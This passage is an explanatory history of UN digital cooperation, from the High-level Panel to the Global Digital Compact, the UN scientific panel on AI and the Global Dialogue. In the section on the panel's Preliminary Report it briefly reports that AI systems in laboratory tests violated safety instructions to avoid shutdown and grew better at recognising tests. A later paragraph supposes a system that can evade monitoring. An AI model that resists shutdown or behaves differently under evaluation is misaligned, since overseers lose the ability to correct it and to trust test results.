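The declaration does not mention the Panel, so the case for the Panel's influence depends on the vocabulary and the people involved. "Digital cooperation" was the Panel's own term. According to the UN Roadmap, Hochschild coordinated the follow-up to the Panel's report as Guterres's special adviser on the anniversary, so the same official was responsible for preparing the anniversary and promoting the Panel's ideas. A year later, ITU's *Digital cooperation is key to Our Common Agenda* discussed the Panel's global commitment and the leaders' digital promise together. This is good circumstantial evidence, though leaders meeting during a pandemic would probably have mentioned internet access even without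 the Panel.

Paragraph 20 of the declaration turned out to matter more than its paragraph on digital technology. In paragraph 20, member states asked Guterres to report back within a year with recommendations "to advance our common agenda". The Panel had answered only to Guterres, but this request came from governments.

### "Our Common Agenda" and the policy brief

Guterres replied in September 2021 with a report, "Our Common Agenda". He proposed a Summit of the Future, with a technology track that would produce a Global Digital Compact. He wrote that the compact would build on the recommendations of his Roadmap, which was his response to the Panel. He suggested it might cover connecting everyone (including all schools), preventing the internet from splitting into national networks, giving people choices about their data, applying human rights online, holding platforms accountable for discrimination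 and misleading content, regulating AI, and treating digital commons as a public good.

In this first version, the UN, governments, companies and civil society would agree on the text together. That was close to the Panel's idea of cooperation, but the General Assembly, where only states negotiate, did not keep this arrangement.

In May 2023 Guterres published an outline of what the Compact should contain, the UN's *A Global Digital Compact*. He presented it as a way to fulfil the 2020 anniversary declaration's promise of a "shared vision on digital cooperation", so the link from the declaration to the Compact is also documented. The outline was much more ambitious than the declaration. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General issues policy brief for Global Digital Compact*, he invited countries to consider a declaration on data rights and a possible "Global Data Compact", and his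 ideas on AI included a high-level advisory body and training for regulators. He also proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to review progress.

By then Rwanda and Sweden were leading the process for member states and took written contributions until April 2023. Zambia later replaced Rwanda. The two ambassadors circulated a first full draft in April 2024 and revised it several times over the summer. Gill, who had worked in the Panel's secretariat, supported them with his staff.

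Many delegations were negotiating on data and AI at the UN for the first time. The UN Foundation (2026) organised informal meetings for diplomats before the formal talks and thought these meetings were essential, because delegates could ask basic questions there without political consequences. The Foundation has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, since a diplomat who does not know what a recommendation algorithm does cannot easily judge a paragraph about one.

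### The main disputes

Western governments and most campaign groups wanted the Compact to include firm references to international human rights law. Russia and several other states gave more weight to sovereignty and to keeping the UN out of domestic affairs. The UN Foundation describes a similar split over AI, in which some countries wanted light rules, some wanted safeguards grounded in human rights, and many mainly wanted the skills to use the technology. Governments kept the references to human rights law but scaled back Guterres's suggestion of an advisory mechanism on digital human rights under OHCHR. The final text only acknowledges the advice OHCHR gives on request, with money it already has or can raise.

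In August 2023 the heads of ICANN and of two regional internet address registries complained publicly that Guterres's proposals counted engineers as part of "civil society", although engineers keep the network running. In July 2024 a group of internet and web pioneers warned in an open letter that governments were writing the Compact largely by themselves and might centralise control of the internet. The signatories included Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and Vint Cerf, who had served on the Panel that made the original proposal.

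Governments did not share the drafting with the engineers, but they gave them some of what they wanted. The final text named the technical community separately and called the IGF the primary multi-stakeholder platform for internet governance. Governments also dropped the Digital Cooperation Forum, which would have competed with the IGF.

The United States, Japan and the EU generally wanted data to cross borders easily, with privacy protected. Many developing countries worried that their citizens' data would leave and the profits would stay abroad. For instance, if a ride-hailing company collects traffic data in Nairobi and uses it to train software in California, Kenya may later have to buy that software. Governments could not settle this in a few months, so they agreed to keep consulting on how their rules differ. The declaration on data rights and the Global Data Compact were both dropped.

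ITU, UNCTAD and the UN's human rights office are all in Geneva, where much of the follow-up to the 2003–2005 information society summit also takes place. Geneva's supporters feared that a new agreement with its own follow-up would move digital policy work and its budgets to New York, where the Tech Envoy was based, and leave small delegations with two parallel processes. As a compromise, governments gave the work on data to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which UNCTAD serves from Geneva, and asked for a proposal for the New York office that became ODET. The argument continued after the Compact was adopted. Digital Watch's *Bridging Visions* (2025) records that officials meeting in Geneva in July 2025 were still discussing how to avoid duplication between the two processes.

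### Adoption

Member states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main document of the Summit of the Future. Russia tried at the last minute to add a paragraph on non-interference in domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the consensus.

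No state forced a vote on the Compact, so officials and newspapers, who often write that all 193 member states adopted it, are correct in the procedural sense. But this wording overstates how much support the Compact had.

### The first four objectives against the Panel's recommendations

The Compact has five objectives. The last, on AI, led to a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026), the Dialogue will next meet on 3–4 May 2027, and South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis are co-chairs of the preparations. The other four objectives overlap to very different degrees with the Panel's recommendations.

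| Objective | Nearest Panel proposal | What governments promised | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close digital divides | 1A to 1D and 2: access, digital public goods, inclusion, metrics, help desks | Finance to connect those offline; every school and hospital connected; support for digital public goods; national surveys of inclusion | Documented in part, through the Roadmap |
| 2. Widen the benefits of the digital economy | None; the Panel discussed trade, tax and competition without recommending rules | Predictable regulation, help for small firms, technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Resemblance |
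| 3. A safe, open digital space that respects human rights | 3A, 3B and 4: rights review, social media, trust and security | Laws that comply with human rights law; no internet shutdowns; demands on companies | Mixed |
| 4. Responsible data governance | Half of 1B: pooled data | A UN working group, national data rules by 2030, more data on the SDGs | Mostly new |

Governments kept the Panel's 2030 deadline for digital access but split the goal into several commitments. They wanted new ways to finance connections for the 2.6 billion people then offline, and named Giga as the model to build on for connecting schools. They set no measurable target for price, promising only to aim for costs within reach of "the widest section" of the population rather than adopting ITU's limit of 2% of national income per head.

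The Compact's passage on digital public goods is the part most clearly drawn from the Roadmap. In it, governments listed open software, data, AI models, standards and content, which is almost the Roadmap's definition in nearly the same order. They seem very unlikely to have arrived at that wording independently.

They put a newer term next to it, "digital public infrastructure", meaning shared systems such as payments and digital identity on which governments and companies can build services. The Panel's 2019 report had praised India's version, but the term more likely came from India's G20 presidency in 2023, which made it a theme. Governments also promised to develop safeguards for such systems. This promise responds to worries about digital identity that the Panel's members had recorded, though the negotiators may not have read them.

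The Compact replaces the Panel's proposed regional help desks with general promises on training. It keeps the call for common metrics, but in a weaker form. Governments are to survey digital inclusion in their own countries and break down the results by income, sex, age, disability and other factors, but each can do this differently, so the results may not be comparable.

The objective on the digital economy covers issues on which the Panel's members had been unable to agree, and governments made little more progress. They acknowledged that technological capacity and market power were concentrated and said this had to be tackled, but not how. The objective does not address how to tax foreign technology companies. It includes technology transfer, a long-standing demand of developing countries that the Panel had not recommended, but only where both sides agree, so a company can decline to share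 its technology.

The Compact's human rights provisions are closer in strength to the Panel's than a reader might expect of a negotiated text. Governments went further than the Panel in one respect, by promising to refrain from internet shutdowns, which the Panel had discussed without recommending against them. They also asked technology companies to assess the effects of their products on human rights and to be more open about how they moderate content and recommend posts. The Panel's commentary had made similar demands, but these ideas had spread widely by 2024, partly through EU law, so the Compact may not have taken them from the Panel.

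The Compact left out the Panel's proposed review of how human rights treaties apply to new technology. Governments wrote that laws on surveillance and encryption should comply with international law, which is as evasive as the Panel's own wording. They narrowed the Panel's separate commitment on trust and security to online safety, particularly for children and for women facing abuse, and left the conduct of states in cyberspace to the UN's existing cyber talks.

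The Compact's main addition to the Panel's proposals is data governance. The Panel had proposed no process for resolving the dispute over cross-border data flows. In the Compact, governments promised to help all countries set up national data rules by 2030 and to increase the data available for monitoring the SDGs by 50%. They also asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to create a working group, which must report to the General Assembly by its 81st session, ending in September 2027. The group includes companies and campaigners alongside governments, which is closer to the Panel's way of working than most of the Compact is.

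The main thing lost in negotiation was frankness. The Panel's members could criticise the UN's own overlaps, describe Apple's dispute with the FBI, and print their disagreements about digital identity. Diplomats needed wording that no government would block, and they usually got it by leaving out the example, the number or the person responsible. In return, the Compact contains commitments that governments accepted, which the Panel's report could not offer. A campaigner whose government has just cut off the internet before an election can now point to a promise that the same government accepted.

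### A promise without penalties

The Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, and resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. No state signed or ratified it, no court can enforce it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The original idea was that companies and organisations would help to agree the text. Instead, they can endorse it on a UN website, which does not create legal duties either.

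The UN tracks the Compact's commitments but does not enforce them. *The Global Digital Compact Year 1* (2025), from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), lists an implementation map and a working group of more than 35 UN bodies. The group leads on 13 milestones under the Pact for the Future and supports 58 others. The public can look up individual commitments online. The UN's page for the 2027 review, *Follow-up and review action 13*, shows one milestone, which is for staff to begin collecting data for a progress report by 30 June 2026. It is marked as in progress.

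That example shows the system's main weakness, that it records tasks UN staff can complete. It doesn't show whether people in Chad can afford a phone connection, and readers have to look that up in ITU's statistics. ITU's estimate of the number of people offline has fallen from the 2.6 billion given in the Compact to 2 billion in 2026, but it is as hard to credit that fall to the Compact as to the Roadmap.

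At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, two years after the Compact's adoption, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) promised to show results from individual countries. The most concrete new item in its programme, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026), was a "Blueprint for National AI Strategies", an online tool and method to take a government from a first decision to a costed strategy. Lesotho is the first country to use it, and has to work out how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce. Lesotho is a sensible choice because it has few officials to spare for writing strategies. It will be some years before anyone can tell whether its strategy has brought it any computing power.

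Other countries presented work they were already doing. Việt Nam's science minister, Vũ Hải Quân, described the digital identity app VNeID and the country's efforts to extend mobile coverage to mountains and islands (Việt Nam News, 2026). He said that Việt Nam supported the Compact as a platform for sharing experience, which is a fair description of its use to a country with its own programme.

Much of the attention to the Compact has gone to AI. In February 2026, according to the UN, Guterres told another intergovernmental body how the UN was advancing the Compact's agenda and named two steps, the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. Both came from the Compact's fifth objective. New institutions like these are easier to announce than gradual progress, such as a fall in the price of mobile data.

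### Where governments stand

The United States joined the consensus on the Compact in 2024 under President Biden, although it preferred light rules and was wary of a larger UN role. Its position hardened after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. *Twenty Years On* (Payne and McDonald, 2026) described a wider American retreat from agreements on human rights, sustainable development and gender equality, all recurring themes in the Compact. Because the Compact is non-binding, the United States can ignore it without withdrawing and work with countries of its choosing, as it does in Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain.

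China supports the Compact and the UN's central role, and in its 2023 contribution to the talks it stressed sovereignty and opposed technological blockades. It also builds its own institutions. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) reports that China led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 members, in Shanghai in July 2026. The two largest AI powers disagree about the value of the UN, but both have an alternative to it.

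The EU is probably the Compact's most consistent supporter among the rich economies. When governments reviewed the information society summit in 2025, the EU proposed wording to reaffirm the Compact and its aim of an inclusive, open and secure digital future. The EU gave up little by doing this, because its laws on privacy, platforms and AI already go further than most of the Compact's provisions on those subjects.

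Developing countries have the most to gain from a universal forum, since they have little say in the smaller ones. The Group of 77, their main negotiating bloc at the UN, makes up about two-thirds of the General Assembly. In July 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the group and China, said that the next divide would increasingly concern "access to the capacity to shape technology". The G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), issued that September, criticized persistent imbalances in the world's technological, trade and financial systems. The group's priorities are money, skills and technology. The Compact offers little of all three, because rich countries and companies would have to supply them and promised no specific amounts.

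### The 2027 review

Governments agreed to hold a high-level meeting on the Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Secretary-General has to write a progress report for the meeting, and Guterres will have left office by then. Before the session opens, the President of the Assembly is to appoint two ambassadors to lead consultations on how the meeting will work. These consultations will determine what the "meaningful participation of all stakeholders" that governments promised means in practice.

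They may also decide how much the meeting covers. Emrys Schoemaker, who works on digital technology at the UN University's policy research centre, argues that this choice matters more than it appears. In a narrow review, governments would go through the Compact's paragraphs and note what had been done. He expects the result to be accurate, uncontested and irrelevant. In a wide review, they would also examine the arrangements that have grown up around the Compact, such as the Shanghai organisation, Pax Silica, the G7's code for AI developers and the new UN mechanism on cyberspace. He favours the wide review, arguing that each of these groups chooses its own members, so the review is the only place where every affected country could assess them together.

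His point about membership is strong, but it is hard to see why the members of those groups would agree. China and the United States would have to let countries outside their groups judge them, in a meeting whose conclusions normally need consensus. Schoemaker writes for a UN institution, and a wider review would make the UN more important. He partly anticipates the problem by recommending that the UN help separate arrangements work together rather than create a new institution above them. He also suggests peer review, in which governments assess one another's record, as they already do on human rights in Geneva. That could work without binding powers, though the reviewers would need clearer measures than most of the Compact provides.

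So far this is more an argument among specialists than an open quarrel between states, and Schoemaker says almost nobody is watching. He also warns that the scope may be fixed before the next Secretary-General takes office in January 2027, though the UN's timetable leaves room for a later decision. Governments have already widened the agenda slightly, which reopens the question of Geneva and New York. According to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*, the outcome of the information society review in December 2025 encouraged the 2027 meeting to consider whether the summit's follow-up and the Compact fit together.

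The terms of reference of the UN working group that tracks the milestones also expire in 2027. Several of the Compact's commitments are due in 2030, so governments will have to decide at the review who will monitor them for the remaining three years.

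## How did the promised AI advisory body lead to the UN's AI panel and dialogue?

Guterres promised a multi-stakeholder advisory body on AI in his June 2020 Roadmap, but he did not appoint one until 26 October 2023. He does not seem to have explained the 40-month delay publicly. Part of the reason was probably administrative, since he had set no date or budget, and until July 2022 the UN had no permanent Tech Envoy to organise the work. Governments that wanted a UN discussion of AI also had one at UNESCO, whose member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021.

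There was also little political demand. In *AI panel races against time*, Guterres (2026) recalled that when he mentioned AI in his first speech to the opening of the General Assembly in 2017, only two other world leaders did. Interest grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI, and Guterres told it that he would set up the advisory body. He did so within about three months, which suggests that the earlier delay was due more to a lack of interest than a lack of time, though by then Gill's office could do the preparatory work.

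### The AI Advisory Body

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Advisory Body) had 39 members, who served in a personal capacity. Its mix of members was similar to that of the 2018 Panel, but its members knew far more about AI. Besides the co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika, they included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and officials, academics and campaigners.

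Several members had links to organisations involved in the Panel's follow-up. Sharad Sharma had co-founded iSPIRT. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was concerned with the extreme risks that the Panel had left out. Vilas Dhar ran the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the second-largest donor to Gill's office. These links were not secret, but they again raised the question of how far the UN should rely on advisers whose organisations fund its work or build the technology.

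The members published an interim report in December 2023, consulted more than 2,000 people, and published their final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", on 19 September 2024. Their central complaint was about who took part in AI governance. They looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the G7's code, and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly developing countries, belonged to none of them. Mills (2026) still uses this figure in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*.

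They made seven recommendations, and governments weakened most of them:

| AI Advisory Body, 2024 | What governments did |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI | Promised it in the Global Digital Compact and created it in 2025 |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | Created one that meets once a year |
| An exchange for AI standards | Asked standards bodies to cooperate |
| A network for training and expertise | Promised partnerships |
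| A global fund for AI | Asked the Secretary-General for options on voluntary funding |
| A global framework for AI data | Set up a working group on data governance in general |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Approved ODET, which covers all digital technology |

The members went further than the Panel by considering an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules. They thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious, but did not recommend it for the time being. Their proposals, like the Panel's, were limited to advice and discussion.

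Judging by the dates, the AI Advisory Body influenced the Compact through its interim report. The final report came out three days before governments adopted the Compact, too late to change it. The ambassadors leading the talks had already put a scientific panel and a dialogue in their first draft that April, four months after the interim report. Guterres credits the AI Advisory Body with the idea of the scientific panel, but the idea was older. In 2018, Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Their proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group.

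### From the Compact to the 2025 resolution

The Compact's fifth objective is to improve the international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity. Governments committed to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and to helping countries that lack skills and computing power. They left the size, membership and duties of the two bodies for later negotiation.

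Spain and Costa Rica led that negotiation. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records consultations with member states in January and February 2025 and one with outside stakeholders. The ambassadors had reached a fourth revised draft by 17 July. On 26 August 2025, 11 months after the Compact, the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote as resolution 79/325.

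Governments confined both bodies to non-military AI. This kept them out of the talks on autonomous weapons, but it also prevents them from taking up the one outright prohibition in the Panel's Recommendation 3C, against delegating life and death decisions to machines.

### How the two bodies work

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the Scientific Panel. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call with published criteria, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

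Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. This is a clear improvement on the 2018 Panel, whose terms of reference contained no such rule. But the Assembly did not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it did not say when a member with an interest should stand aside. If a researcher at an AI company helps draft a chapter on the safety of that company's products, readers may be unable to find out what she declared.

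The members must write one summary report a year and can also publish shorter briefs on specific topics. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Their work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, they can report that a type of safety test often misses dangerous behaviour, but should not tell a government to ban models that have passed only that test. The co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

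The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alongside an existing UN event and alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society groups join a plenary session, and ministers have their own segment. Participants hear the Scientific Panel's report and discuss themes such as safety, human rights, training, open-source software and whether countries' rules can work together. Two diplomats, again one each from a developed and a developing country, chair the meeting and write a summary. Governments do not have to agree on the wording, so the chairs can record disputes that a negotiated text would leave out.

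It makes sense to keep the panel and the dialogue separate, because governments that had to agree on the evidence would bargain over it, and scientists who proposed rules would give opponents of those rules a motive to attack the science. The IPCC's member governments, by contrast, approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to reject the findings later. The Scientific Panel controls its own text, so it can publish sooner, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily ignore it.

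Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that scientific bodies that advise governments lose authority without a "fragile equilibrium" between political legitimacy and scientific credibility.

### The appointment and the American objection

The UN formally launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, and opened the call for candidates for the Scientific Panel. More than 2,600 people applied. ITU, UNESCO and ODET reviewed the candidates, and Guterres sent the Assembly his list in February 2026.

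On 12 February the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed all 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 member states did not vote.

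AP (2026) reported that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Scientific Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

Her last complaint has some basis. The UN had published its criteria and the number of applicants, but three UN bodies did the review, and a rejected candidate could not easily find out why. The charge of overreach is weaker, because the Scientific Panel cannot regulate anything. American policy had also changed. In March 2024 the Assembly had adopted, without a vote, a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the United States had drafted. The United States also did not force a vote in August 2025, when President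 Trump was already in office and the Assembly decided to create the Scientific Panel.

Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. The British delegate voted in favour but urged the panel's members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

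The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are African. India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore each have a member, whereas the 2018 Panel had nobody from South or Southeast Asia. Some members have links to large companies. Wang Jian of China, for instance, founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Maria Ressa, who had been vice-chair of the IGF Leadership Panel.

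Bengio already led the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that a group of governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Both that report and the UN panel's assessment cover the risks of the most capable systems. The UN panel covers a wider range of subjects, including jobs, culture and children, and nearly every region helped choose its members.

### The Preliminary Report

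The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a Preliminary Report on 1 July. They endorsed it as a "broad consensus", though not every member accepted every point.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) included loss of control among the risks of AI, a risk the 2019 Panel had left out. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking", and that systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable.

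The members also cited recent estimates that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so they depended on systems they could not build, inspect or audit.

The members called the main difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but AI changes so quickly that the evidence may arrive too late. The yearly report has the same problem. The short briefs could help if the members write them quickly.

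At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), a firmer conclusion than the members' mandate allowed them to draw. This division of labour is the right one, because a political leader can recommend action while the scientists stay out of the argument. In practice, the co-chairs blurred it. Ressa said in the United Nations (2026) press release that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", which is a political judgement as much as a scientific one.

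In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) also criticised the report, arguing that the members had defined AI as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who develop and train them. He found this at odds with a later passage in which they traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. He worried that policymakers would copy the definition and overlook who is accountable.

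The criticism of the wording is reasonable, and it concerns the point the 2019 Panel had pressed hardest, that a human must be accountable for what a machine does. The members wrote at length about the few companies that build the leading models, so a reader of the whole document would be unlikely to think that AI had no makers. But legislators often copy definitions without the surrounding text.

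### The first Global Dialogue and the November vote

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it. Diplomats had less than a week to read the Scientific Panel's report before the meeting. The UN expected more than 30 of the panel's 40 members to attend, so diplomats could question the people who had written the report.

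The Geneva meeting's formal product was to be a summary by the co-chairs. The Assembly had not provided for a negotiated declaration, so the meeting would not produce commitments. The first chance for a firmer outcome is the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These would not be binding, but they will feed into the 2027 review of the Compact.

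Governments were already arguing about the two bodies before then. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on support for the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian press reports 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, according to the Russian news agency TASS, and Brazil, China and India voted for it. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

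The vote drew much less support than February's, but it was on a different question. The EU, which had welcomed the Scientific Panel, voted against the Russian draft because it saw the text as an attempt to influence another UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. A Russian diplomat told the press that Western states objected because they disliked the draft's passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and countries from monopolising AI.

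The dispute is more about who steers the two bodies than about whether they should exist. Mexico voted in favour but wanted governments to respect the mandates they had already agreed. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

### How much of this was the Panel's idea?

The AI panel's yearly scientific assessment directly addresses one of the 2019 Panel's complaints, that reliable evidence on digital technology was scarce. But the 2019 Panel did not propose such an assessment for AI. It suggested shared research and observatories as parts of its three governance models, and Recommendation 3C called only for more cooperation on standards.

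The 2018 Panel and the AI Advisory Body each put executives, officials and campaigners in one group and asked them for policy advice. The UN then split this multi-stakeholder membership between two bodies. The Scientific Panel consists mostly of researchers, and other stakeholders can speak at the Dialogue. But when the Dialogue's co-chairs start to look for common understandings, governments negotiate among themselves and outsiders can only contribute. This arrangement is further from the 2018 Panel's idea of cooperation than either advisory group was.

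Neither the UN's AI panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone, which is fully consistent with the High-level Panel's preference for soft law. The Dialogue is in some ways like the IGF, since both are annual open meetings that end in a summary. The High-level Panel had criticised this format for producing too few results. The Dialogue has two advantages over the IGF: a scientific report to discuss and a fixed place in a later negotiation.

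Gill is the most direct link between the two panels. He helped run the High-level Panel's secretariat, oversaw the AI Advisory Body as Envoy and now coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat. The High-level Panel's ideas went through the Roadmap, the AI Advisory Body and the Compact before governments acted on them, and each stage added more than the Panel had supplied.

### Should the UN have a role in governing AI?

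The strongest argument for a UN forum is its broad membership. A company in California can change what a chatbot tells people in Malawi about their health, and Malawi has a vote at the UN but no seat in the G7 or the OECD. The UN Foundation argues that without such a forum, a small number of countries and companies will shape the rules without everyone else. Rules that nearly every government has helped to write are also harder to dismiss as serving one country's industry.

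The Scientific Panel offers small states more practical help. A health ministry choosing an AI system has to rely largely on what the vendor tells it. A free assessment by the panel's 40 scientists, who come from 37 countries, helps its officials ask better questions.

The UN Foundation, which supports a UN role, concedes that "legitimacy alone is no longer enough" and writes that the UN has to produce results people can use, for instance by helping different countries' rules and standards work together. This is a modest aim, and probably the right one for an organisation without enforcement powers.

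The main argument against the Scientific Panel is that the UN has no leverage over AI laboratories. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The Assembly gave the Panel no right to test a model before release or to see a company's internal results, so its members must rely on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish. If a laboratory found that its newest system could evade monitoring, the Panel might not learn of it until the press reported it. National governments can demand more from companies in their own territory, but the United States, which has the most such companies, voted against appointing the Panel's members.

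The UN is also slow. Governments promised the Scientific Panel in September 2024, and its first report came out 21 months later. The report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled three to five times between the promise and the report. Yearly reports will be quicker because nobody has to negotiate the rules again, but they will still describe systems that companies have already replaced.

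Uncertain funding makes this worse. The Assembly told Guterres to provide staff for both bodies "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily. At the end of 2025, member states owed a record $1.57 billion to the UN's regular budget, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). When a journalist asked Guterres in February how a system with no money would support the Scientific Panel, he replied that he had no doubt about finding funds. Donors must make their contributions public, which reduces the risk of hidden influence, but both bodies still depend on voluntary contributions.

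The most important negotiations on AI may happen outside the UN. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. According to the Scientific Panel, the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a limit that both accepted would cover most of the world's advanced AI development. A General Assembly resolution could not do that without them. They disagree about the UN's role. At a Security Council meeting that month, the American representative opposed global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation, the Russian technology site CNews reported.

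The UN bodies can still be useful, because two powers negotiating in private have little reason to consider the effects on the other 191 member states, and neither is likely to trust the other's account of the risks. A shared assessment by scientists from both countries and 35 others could give them common facts to start from. But if Washington and Beijing reach an agreement, other governments will probably get to discuss it at the UN only after the two have settled the terms.
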